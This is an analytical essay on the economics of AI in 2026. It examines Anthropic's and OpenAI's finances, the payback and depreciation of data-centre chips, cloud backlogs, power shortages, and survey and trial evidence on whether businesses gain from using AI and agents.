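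If models do last only six months to a year, it hardly matters in the long run whether a lab books the cost of training at once or spreads it over each model's life, because the full cost reaches the accounts within about a year either way. The choice matters mainly while spending is growing fast, as it is now.

Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter after paying for all its research, including work on models it had not yet released, which is good evidence for the defenders. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are harder to defend, because treating training as an investment would not make that year profitable. Even without any research and development spending, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of $1.7 billion, since marketing and other overheads exceeded its gross profit.

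### Price cuts, free users and open-weight models

Price cuts have begun to reduce Anthropic's revenue growth, though so far not by much. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its sales between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other factors must have added about $6 billion, ten times what the price cuts took away.

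Prices could fall faster. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's margins in mind, now that Anthropic has had to publish its costs. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use, so a cut in token prices would affect most of its sales immediately.

Cheaper computing helps, but falling prices can outweigh the savings. Suppose a lab sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 producing them. If competition halves the price and better chips halve the cost, the gross margin is still 60%, but the lab keeps $3 per million tokens instead of $6. It has to sell twice as many tokens to pay for the same research. A lab can report steady gross margins while it gets further from an operating profit.

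Free users are a bigger concern for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by mid-2026. Dividing OpenAI's 2025 figures by that number gives revenue of less than $15 a user and a serving cost of about $8. These estimates are rough because the user count is from a later date, and they average subscribers with people who pay nothing. Free users may later subscribe or attract advertisers, but until then they are a cost. Agents need so much more computing that a lab offering them for free could quickly lose its margin.

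Anthropic depends less on consumers. PitchBook (2026) put enterprise customers at 80% of its business. That protects it from the cost of free users but leaves it more exposed to corporate buyers who compare prices.

Those buyers can increasingly choose open-weight models, which anyone can download, so any cloud company can run them and compete on price. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an American alternative to the Chinese models that lead this market. Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

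Whether Ergo is cheaper depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo, and each failed task takes $50 of an engineer's time to repair. Opus then costs $17.50 a task on average, and Ergo $18.50. Ergo is cheaper only if a repair costs less than $45. Customers therefore have good reason to keep paying for the best model when the work is difficult and mistakes are expensive.

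However, a customer can use both models. Software often comes with automatic tests, which can detect a failed attempt at almost no cost. The customer could give every task to Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. That would cost $4.50 a task instead of $10, and it should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. Anthropic's sales to this customer would fall by 65%, from $10 a task to $3.50, even though Opus was still the better model. This is probably a bigger threat to Anthropic than customers abandoning Claude altogether. Using both models works less well for legal advice or research, where someone has to read the answer to find out whether it is wrong.

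So far, sales growth has far outweighed these pressures. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Experienced forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The labs' third-quarter revenue of about $27 billion, equivalent to $108 billion a year, supports his count.

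Existing customers account for much of this growth. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers who were only trying Claude out would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, although a company can also spend more before it knows whether the spending is worthwhile.

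### A skeptical reading of Anthropic's accounts

*Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) argues that Anthropic will never look better than it does in its prospectus. Zitron accuses the company of misleading investors, but his argument does not depend on bad faith. Anthropic made its second-quarter profit when sales grew much faster than the compute it had ordered more than a year before. It has since ordered far more, and by November its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It cannot cancel much of that. Zitron concludes that the company going public is very different from the one that made the profit.

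The scale of those commitments is the strongest part of his argument. If Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the second quarter, it would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue to pay for $895 billion of compute. Bringing in that much would take 27 years at its third-quarter rate of sales. Some of the contracts run for as long as two decades, but others are much shorter, including $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic therefore has to keep increasing its sales just to maintain its margins.

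Kedrosky adds that Anthropic earned more from interest in the first half of the year than it lost on its operations. That interest will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash that earns it, so it should not count as evidence that selling AI is profitable.

The new leases will also make Anthropic's profits harder to compare with earlier ones. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service and booked the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like investments. If they count as finance leases, as this treatment suggests, part of the rent will appear as interest, which operating profit leaves out. Accountants class most of the remaining payments as repayment of debt, so those will not reduce cash from operations. Anthropic could then report a higher operating profit and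 stronger operating cash flow for the same computers at the same rent.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is already profitable and brings in cash. The net loss, which had reached $104 billion by the end of September, is still mostly the paper loss on convertible notes. He points out that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion at the end of June, so building a business with $11.6 billion of quarterly revenue had used only about $10 billion of its investors' cash. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

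His reply is convincing about the past, except that "profitable" fits the second quarter but not the first nine months as a whole. It is less convincing about the spending commitments. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) accepts that Anthropic is in good shape but calculates that it will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. He thinks it will easily be able to pay if growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is nearing its limit.

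Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. Revenue would pass $200 billion a year in three more quarters if it kept growing at that quarter's rate of 47%, or in about a year and a half at 20% a quarter. Either rate is possible for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in the previous year, but Anthropic warns that growth will slow, possibly by a lot. It has time to adjust, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue, but the new contracts will push compute spending well above that rate.

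## Do data centres earn back what they cost?

Data centres are bringing their owners more revenue and, at Amazon, wider margins, but they have not yet earned back the cash spent on them. A new data centre can earn a reasonable return at the rents AI labs have agreed to pay, provided its chips stay valuable for about five years. Huang's suggestion that data centres now pay for themselves within a year is much harder to believe.

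### Cloud profits and cash flow

Amazon offers the clearest test of "compute is revenue" because it reports the profit of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), separately from its shops. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion between July and September 2026, 39% more than a year earlier. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, and its operating margin rose from about 35% to 39%. AWS therefore kept about 49 cents of each additional dollar of sales as operating profit, after depreciation.

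This is good evidence for Huang's claim and fits Kress's remark that the hyperscalers' margins were widening. But AWS also sells ordinary storage and databases, so its AI business could be earning much more or much less than 39%. Some of the growth clearly comes from AI, since large American companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to AI models.

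Amazon's cash flow looks much worse. In the 12 months to September, the whole company generated $168.3 billion of cash from operations, 29% more than in the previous 12 months. Its free cash flow still fell from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, so it must have spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, kept the 2026 capital spending plan at $220 billion, which also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's call with analysts.

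AWS's quarterly operating profit was $6.4 billion higher than a year before, or $25.6 billion at an annual rate, which is a rough pre-tax return of 12% on the $211 billion spent. The true return on AI data centres may be higher, since some of the money went on warehouses and on buildings that have yet to open. It may also be lower, since AWS would probably have earned more from its older services anyway. A 12% return is respectable for a large company but far from the "insanely profitable" business that Huang described.

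Most of the depreciation is still to come. Suppose Amazon spent $150 billion of the $211 billion on AI data centres, with two thirds going to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings and power systems that last twenty. Depreciation on that one year's spending would be $22.5 billion a year, or $5.6 billion a quarter, nearly a third of AWS's latest quarterly profit. AWS has already recorded some of this. It could absorb the rest if sales grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Jassy expects, but it would have to record the same depreciation if sales stalled.

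| July to September 2026, $ billion | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Capital spending | Backlog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon (AWS) | 46.0 | 39% | 75.9 | 578 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 33.2 | 48% | 45.2 | 677 |
| CoreWeave | 3.7 | 168% | 37–39 (all of 2026) | 132.5 |

Capital spending in the table covers each whole company, and Microsoft's backlog includes software as well as computing.

Microsoft reported quarterly revenue for Azure, its cloud computing business, for the first time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft kept about half of its total revenue as operating profit, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, but that figure includes Office and Windows, so readers can infer little from it about what Azure's chips earn.

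Azure grew faster than analysts had expected in a quarter when Microsoft spent less than it had planned. According to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said engineers had got more work out of existing chips and that tokens from the best models had sold for more than the company expected. These higher prices support Huang's view of demand. The engineers' efficiency gains are more awkward for him, because they show that a cloud company can sell more AI without buying more from Nvidia.

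Alphabet had a harder quarter. D'Innocenzio reports that it spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment, used up more cash, and grew less than analysts had expected. Alphabet and Meta both use many of their chips in their own products, so the return appears mostly as extra advertising sales, which are hard to separate from sales they would have made anyway.

CoreWeave has no older business whose profits could mask how its data centres perform. It had revenue of $3.66 billion and a net loss of $709 million, after $846 million of net interest, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Ignoring tax, it would have made about $137 million without the interest, or 4 cents per dollar of revenue. So its chips earned slightly more than they cost to own and run, but not nearly enough to cover the interest.

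A young company that is building quickly often has results like these, because it borrows for data centres before they open. In 2026, CoreWeave plans to spend nearly three times its revenue for the year on new capacity. Its results are weak evidence that renting out chips can never be profitable, but they show that a company can fill its data centres, more than double its sales and still lose money.

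### One gigawatt, worked through

Huang puts the price of a new one-gigawatt data centre at $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia. These figures make it possible to estimate what the data centre has to earn.

Suppose the Nvidia equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty. Kress similarly said that the planned Portsmouth campus, which OpenAI will use, could last 20 years and go through several generations of chips. Depreciation is then $8 billion a year on the Nvidia equipment and $1 billion on the rest. At full load all year, the centre uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $0.6 billion at 7 cents each. The total is $9.6 billion a year before staff, maintenance and finance.

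| Life of the Nvidia equipment | Its depreciation, $ billion a year | Other depreciation and electricity | Total cost | Yearly rent needed for a 9% return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three years | 13.3 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Five years | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Six years | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 11.7 |

The last column shows the rent needed to cover electricity, repay the $60 billion over the life of the assets and earn investors 9% a year on the money not yet repaid. This rent also leaves out staff, maintenance and tax.

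Electricity is a small part of the data centre's cost. Doubling its price would add $0.6 billion a year, while cutting the life of the chips from five years to three would add more than $5 billion. Whether the data centre pays off therefore depends far more on how long the chips generate revenue than on the price of power.

The rent in the biggest published contract is just above break-even. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. That is $13.3 billion per gigawatt each year, compared with the break-even rent of $13.1 billion in the table. Oracle may pay less than $60 billion a gigawatt for some of this capacity, which would leave it better off. But it must also pay for staff and repairs, and it depends on a customer that was losing a lot of money.

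CoreWeave has earned less, roughly $9.3 billion a year per gigawatt, based on revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about 590 megawatts running at the end of it. Much of that capacity used older chips, so it cost less to build. For capacity built at Huang's current price, the same rent would not even cover depreciation and electricity.

Short-notice rents for compute can be much higher, as Anthropic's third-quarter bill showed. But an owner cannot count on such rents for five years, since customers pay them only while capacity is scarce. Returns also depend on occupancy. If the data centre in the example charged Oracle's rate but rented out only 80% of its capacity, it would collect $10.7 billion a year. It would still report a small profit before staff and maintenance, but investors would earn much less than 9%.

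Based on these figures, a new data centre could pay off, but with little room for error. Before staff, maintenance and finance costs, a full data centre with $13.3 billion in annual revenue makes $5 billion a year if its chips last six years, but loses $1.6 billion a year if they last three.

### Huang's one-year payback

At the end of the August call, Huang said he had heard, without saying from whom, "that return on investment capital is now less than a year". Return on invested capital is a percentage, so he presumably meant the payback period, the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. He added that "we're talking about $50 billion data centers", although he had given a price of $60 billion earlier in the call.

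To pay for itself within a year, a $60 billion data centre would need to bring in about $60 billion in cash after running costs. OpenAI's contract with Oracle brings in $13.3 billion a year, or $12.7 billion after electricity. At that rate, the data centre takes 4.7 years to earn back its cost, and a $50 billion one takes 3.9 years. Earning back the cost of the Nvidia equipment alone takes more than three years.

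Amazon's accounts do not support the remark either. The company spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025. If that money had come back within a year, Amazon's cash from operations should have risen by close to $116 billion, but it rose by $37.6 billion. Even if the new equipment produced all of that increase, it would take about three years to pay back. Some of the spending went on warehouses, which nobody expects to pay back in a year, but that alone does not explain so large a gap.

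Huang may have heard a figure about the labs instead. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If it paid Oracle's rate, each gigawatt it rented would have supported about $28 billion of sales a year. Some of that compute trained models, and if half of it served customers, each gigawatt serving them would have supported about $55 billion of sales a year, close to the price of a data centre.

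That reading, probably the most charitable one, counts sales as profit. It also leaves out the other gigawatt, which is used to train the models, and without them there would be nothing to sell. The sales revenue goes to the lab, while the cloud company that paid for the data centre gets only the rent.

Borrowing could also make the remark technically true. Suppose an owner puts in $6 billion and borrows the other $54 billion at 8%. The first year's rent leaves it with $8.4 billion after electricity and $4.3 billion of interest, which is more than it put in. But it still owes $54 billion, and its chips are a year older.

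Or the remark may have been a forecast for Vera Rubin. Nvidia says the system processes 30 times as much per megawatt as its predecessor. A company that could sell all that extra output at the old price would recover its money within weeks. But prices would fall once many companies had the same system. Vera Rubin had also just begun shipping that month, so nobody could yet have earned back the cost of a data centre equipped with it.

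The remark deserves very little weight without a source. Data centres that take three or four years to earn back their cost could still be excellent investments, as long as the chips last much longer than that.

### How long does a chip stay valuable?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued on X in November 2025 that the cloud companies were overstating their profits. He thinks their chips will not last as long as they assume, so they are spreading the cost over too many years. Nvidia releases a better chip at least every two or three years, yet the companies had been assuming longer and longer lives for their computers. Burry estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

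Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. It said customers were still heavily using the A100, a chip it released in 2020. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, offered better evidence, because it concerned prices. When a customer's contract for a group of H100s, a chip from 2022, expired, CoreWeave quickly rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

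The companies disagreed about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the speed of progress in AI. That same month Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Both firms buy similar equipment, so unless they use it very differently, at least one of them was probably wrong.

Huang has undermined Nvidia's reply. At a conference in March 2025, while promoting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, he joked that once they were shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. In August 2026 Nvidia was still selling a few Hopper chips to China, but at a lower margin than its other products, and American export rules kept those customers from buying anything newer.

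Burry and his critics are partly talking about different things, since a chip can still work but earn too little to justify its space. In the one-gigawatt example, electricity costs only $0.6 billion a year, so an owner with spare room would keep old chips running even if their rent fell by 90%. That supports the companies' position, although chips earning a tenth of their original rent would recover little of their cost.

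But an owner without spare room has to consider what new chips could earn in the same place. Suppose a new set would bring in $13.3 billion a year, and the owner needs $10.3 billion of that to repay the $40 billion price with a 9% return. That leaves $3 billion a year. Once the old chips' rent falls below that amount, the owner should replace them, even though the rent would still cover their electricity several times over. If new chips could bring in $20 billion a year, the threshold would be $9.7 billion, and the old chips' rent could fall below it while they were still quite new.

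Operators therefore retire chips sooner when power is scarce and keep them longer when chips are scarce. Both were scarce in 2026. Kress said in August that every cloud company was using all of its Nvidia compute, which suggests that customers still wanted the older chips. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-notice rentals suggests the same, since a customer with cheaper alternatives would not have paid so much.

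Burry's estimate of a chip life of two or three years therefore looks too short for chips already in use. He may still be right about the chips companies are buying now, because high rents for old chips during a shortage are poor evidence of what they will earn after it. Neoclouds alone expected to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. Nvidia expected the shortage to last at least until January 2028. If it ended then, a chip installed in late 2026 would be little more than a year old, with most of a five-year life left.

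Huang argues that Nvidia's chips will hold their value because they can do every kind of AI work. An owner can train a model on them this year and use them to serve customers later, which is an advantage over chips designed for one task. But even a versatile chip is a bad deal if a newer one can do the same work at one thirty-fifth of the cost, as Nvidia says Vera Rubin can compared with its predecessor. The rapid progress Nvidia cites to sell new chips is also the best argument for depreciating old ones faster.

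Companies that have misjudged how long their chips will keep their value will have to correct their accounts later. A company that spreads a $40 billion chip purchase evenly over six years would still list the chips at $20 billion after three. If they were worth only $5 billion by then, it would have to record a $15 billion loss, and the profits it had already reported would have been too high.

### Chips waiting for power

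Some chips lose value before anyone switches them on. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company's main problem had shifted from a lack of chips to a lack of buildings close enough to power. He said Microsoft could end up with chips in storage that it could not plug in.

A similar story about Amazon appeared in October 2026. Sterling recounts that Business Insider had obtained company emails from August describing "Early Rack Receipt", a process under which Amazon accepts cabinets of Nvidia equipment before it can use them. Amazon expected to take in about $5 billion of equipment this way, with about $3 billion more arriving each month. A spokesperson said it was routine to keep hardware near the sites where it will go. The company did not say how many cabinets were in storage or how long they had been there.

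The report does not contradict Jassy, who said that customers were "gobbling up" AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. He was talking about chips that Amazon had already installed. If Amazon was waiting for power, it could have had eager customers while other chips sat uninstalled in a warehouse.

On these figures, the cost to Amazon is modest. Equipment worth $5 billion that lasts five years loses about $83 million in value each month it sits idle, if its value falls evenly. Even $3 billion a month of early deliveries would be about an eighth of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter. A few weeks in storage would hardly matter, though a year would use up a fifth of the equipment's life.

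The timing could make it worse, because the cabinets contained GB300s, which Vera Rubin is replacing. If Nvidia's figures are right, by the time a GB300 that is not switched on until 2027 starts running, competitors will be able to produce tokens far more cheaply. Amazon would then have missed the months in which the equipment could have earned the most.

Idle chips also make their buyers' reported profits look better than they should. A company normally starts to depreciate equipment only when it is ready for use, so buying chips that sit in a warehouse reduces its cash but not its operating profit. Nvidia has already counted these chips as sales, but their buyers earn no revenue from them until they are in use.

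Power will probably hold back many more data centres. According to a Reuters report that Sterling cites, Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centres would be 32 gigawatts short of the power they need through 2028, a shortfall of about a third. Nvidia's equipment for that much capacity would cost nearly $1.3 trillion at current prices. Companies are unlikely to buy it all and leave it in storage, since they can delay orders once they know a site will be late. Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, partly because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late.

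The power shortage benefits owners that already have electricity, because it keeps competitors out and rents high. It also means that buying more chips is not enough to increase revenue. A cloud company with 100 megawatts of spare chips but no spare electricity cannot sell any computing from those chips.

### Who owes the $2 trillion?

Huang and Kress both cited the cloud industry's backlog of more than $2 trillion as evidence that customers would fill the new data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave accounted for nearly $1.4 trillion by the end of September. Signed contracts like these are better evidence than a forecast, but a large part of the money is due from a few labs.

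OpenAI is the easiest customer to trace. In October 2025 Microsoft reported a backlog of $392 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the backlog covered many products and customers of all sizes, and that the contracts lasted about two years on average (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). She took this to mean that customers planned to use their orders fairly soon. But she also said OpenAI's commitments made up a substantial part of that quarter's new orders, which had more than doubled (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

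Microsoft's $392 billion backlog did not include another $250 billion that OpenAI committed to spending on Azure after the quarter ended on 30 September. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, which had reached $625 billion. By September the backlog was $677 billion, $285 billion more than a year earlier, so OpenAI's contract probably accounts for most of the increase. New orders in the latest quarter were 12% lower than a year before, when Microsoft had signed an unusually large Azure contract.

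OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion of Microsoft's backlog in January. With its $300 billion Oracle contract and the $38 billion contract it signed with Amazon in November 2025, its total is roughly $620 billion, or 31% of the $2 trillion. Anthropic had contracts worth about $630 billion by Tully's count, though some are with companies such as SpaceX that may not be in Nvidia's total. If half of that is in the cloud backlog, the two labs owe about $935 billion, nearly half of the total. This is a rough estimate, since the contracts date from different months and the labs have already used some of what they ordered.

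OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $40 billion a year, so the $620 billion it has promised to pay is more than 15 years of sales at that rate. To pay it, OpenAI will need to increase its revenue several times over or keep raising money from investors. If it cannot, Microsoft and Oracle could rent the capacity to someone else, but they would probably be competing with other owners for tenants and charging much lower rents.

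The total may also count some demand twice. Meta and Oracle, which own large data centres themselves, signed new contracts with AWS in the third quarter. Kress said that hyperscalers were also renting from neoclouds to add to their own capacity. If a lab signs a contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft rents the chips from a neocloud, Microsoft and the neocloud can both record a backlog for the same work. Nvidia did not say whether its figure allowed for this.

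The cloud companies still have to build much of what they have sold, so their backlog is not the same as profit. If the whole $2 trillion consisted of five-year rentals at Oracle's rate, each gigawatt would bring in about $67 billion over the five years, and the industry would need 30 gigawatts to fulfil the contracts. Those would cost $1.8 trillion to build at Huang's price. The actual cost would be lower, because the backlog includes software and ordinary cloud services that need far less equipment, and some of the data centres already exist. But most of the revenue from AI contracts is needed to cover the cost of building the data centres.

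Some customers now pay part of the bill in advance, which makes their promises more credible. According to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), CoreWeave received $2.1 billion of these advances in the third quarter, more than its total cash from operations. Companies usually count such advances as operating cash. If CoreWeave did, its operations would have used up money without them. Even with the advances, its free cash flow was about minus $7.5 billion. It expected $9 billion in prepayments, about 7% of its backlog. Customers will pay most of the rest only after CoreWeave has built the data centres.

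## Do the businesses that buy AI gain more than they spend?

Just before Nvidia published its August results, Bill Birmingham, a managing director at the investment firm Rex Financial, wrote that Nvidia was raising prices by about 15% to cover rising memory costs. He called this dangerous because customers' return on AI was "still unknown" (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

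Birmingham may have been thinking of the cloud companies, Nvidia's direct customers, but his objection is most serious when applied to the banks, software firms and other businesses that use AI in their work. Investors and the cloud companies' older businesses can fund AI spending for a few years. In the long run, the money has to come from users, who will keep paying only if AI is worth more to them than it costs.

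The price rise alone probably won't drive many customers away. If about 32 cents of a customer's dollar ends up with Nvidia, as roughly estimated earlier, a 15% rise adds about 5 cents once every company in the chain has passed it on. A business that gains $2 for each dollar it spends on AI would barely notice, but one that gains $1.03 would start to lose money. It is hard to tell which kind is more common.

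Cheap chatbot subscriptions probably pay for themselves at most companies whose staff use them. There is much less evidence about heavy use of agents, which the companies building data centres are counting on.

### What executives report

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and an Australian university asked them the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026 (NBER, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*). About 69% of the firms used AI. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Gizmodo seems to have drawn on the first version of this survey when it objected to Huang's slogan in February.

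The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%.

The executives' answers about the past three years are weak evidence that AI isn't worth buying, because companies didn't have useful agents for most of that time. The executives also used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI had doubled their output in those hours, their overall productivity would have risen by less than 4%.

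AI can also pay for itself through a gain too small to notice. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month. The subscription pays for itself if it makes the employee 0.24% more productive, which means saving about six minutes in a 40-hour week. Few executives could detect a gain that small, so many who reported no effect may have been making money on their subscriptions. Others may have reported no effect because nobody used the chatbots they were paying for.

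American finance chiefs were more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, most of them in late 2025, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives said AI had made their workers more productive, and they expected larger gains in 2026 (Atlanta Fed, 2026). The gains were largest in finance and highly skilled services.

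The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. If nine companies gain nothing and the tenth gains 10%, the average gain is 1%, even though nine in ten report no effect. The finance chiefs may also have been keener on AI than most executives, because about a fifth of the responses to their survey came from additional panels, which included Duke University graduates working in finance and technology.

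Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. They think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive. For example, a software team that uses AI to finish a product in six months instead of nine is already more productive, but the company sells nothing until customers have tried the product. This explanation is plausible, and it fits their finding that most of the gains came from new products and higher demand. But executives who chose to spend money on AI may also overestimate what it has done for them.

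Most of the companies in this survey used AI widely but not deeply, mainly through subscriptions. This matters for Nvidia because subscriptions bring in little revenue. If 100 million office workers each had a $20 monthly subscription, AI companies would collect $24 billion a year, less than OpenAI and Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. Every subscription could be worth far more to the buyer than it cost, and together they would still cover only about 2% of the $1.3 trillion that Kress expected the largest hyperscalers to spend in 2027.

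A much gloomier figure from 2025 still comes up in arguments about AI. *The GenAI Divide*, a report by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on a small and unrepresentative sample of 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and about 300 publicly announced projects. The remaining 5% had put a specialised AI tool into regular use with a measurable effect. But only about 20% of organisations had piloted such a tool, so roughly a quarter of those that did succeeded. The report also found that many employees used their own chatbots for work, but it did not count any time this saved as a return.

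Most executives in the 2026 surveys still saw no effect of AI on productivity, which partly supports the pessimistic view. But the surveys don't support the claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail, because their questions covered whole companies rather than individual projects.

### Trials, company examples and repeat customers

A controlled trial is better evidence than an executive's impression. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

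METR repeated the trial with newer tools later that year. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. Programmers working on familiar code are hardly typical of office workers, and both trials are too old to be good evidence about the agents of late 2026. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved, including favourable ones from finance chiefs.

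Accounts of individual companies are more vivid but include fewer numbers. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026), Stringham, a consultant who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, describes professional services firms whose junior staff once needed up to a week to sort a new client's documents. With AI, he says, the work can take less than a day. If a junior employee costs $400 a day, cutting the work from five days to one saves about $1,600 a client, minus the cost of the AI and of checking its work. Stringham sells this kind of help and doesn't give those costs, but the task is promising because a company can easily time it before and after adopting AI.

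He also recalls that the payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI to cut the cost of customer service. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far and planned to hire people again. If Klarna had calculated its return a year earlier, it would have counted the saved wages but missed the harm to its service. IKEA, by contrast, retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers, many of them as remote interior design advisers, as its AI assistant took over routine questions. The benefit to IKEA therefore depends partly on how much furniture those advisers sell, which a tally of saved wages would leave out.

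The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk control. Companies could still profit overall if that happens. For example, a company that spends $1 million on each of ten projects and cancels four makes a profit if the other six bring in $2 million each.

Customers' behaviour is the best evidence that agents are useful. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Several of the researchers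 work for OpenAI, but the growth is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, which show existing customers spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Repeat customers may not have checked whether agents are worth the money. Stringham says too many companies set AI budgets out of fear of falling behind, without a particular problem to solve. ITPro reported in September that businesses were struggling with the rising cost of AI. If most of them are still experimenting, their spending could fall sharply once finance departments start asking for results.

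### OpenAI's own use of agents

OpenAI is one of the heaviest users of its own agents. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often they complete the tasks researchers give them without help. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

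The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz says the figure was $14 in late March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

Whether $2,400 a day is worth paying depends mostly on how much the researcher costs. The table assumes a year of 240 eight-hour working days and counts only the time saved.

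| Yearly cost of the employee | Cost per hour | Work the agents must replace each day |
|---|---:|---:|
| $200,000 | $104 | 23 hours |
| $500,000 | $260 | 9.2 hours |
| $1 million | $521 | 4.6 hours |
| $2 million | $1,042 | 2.3 hours |

Leading AI researchers are extremely well paid, so $1 million a year, including shares, is a plausible cost for each one. At that cost, the agents have to save a researcher a little over half of each working day to cover the median bill. Most researchers had several agents running at once, so the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Each eight hours of agent time therefore has to replace only about 50 minutes of a researcher's work. That seems achievable, although the calculation compares average running time with the median bill.

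Someone also has to explain each task and check the result. If that takes half an hour for a three-hour task and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, each attempt saves 1.38 hours on average, or 0.88 hours after explaining and checking. The million-dollar researcher would need to hand over about five such tasks a day to justify the bill. At March's success rate of 23%, the net saving would be only 0.19 hours per attempt. The net saving more than quadrupled when the success rate doubled because explaining and checking take just as long when the agent fails.

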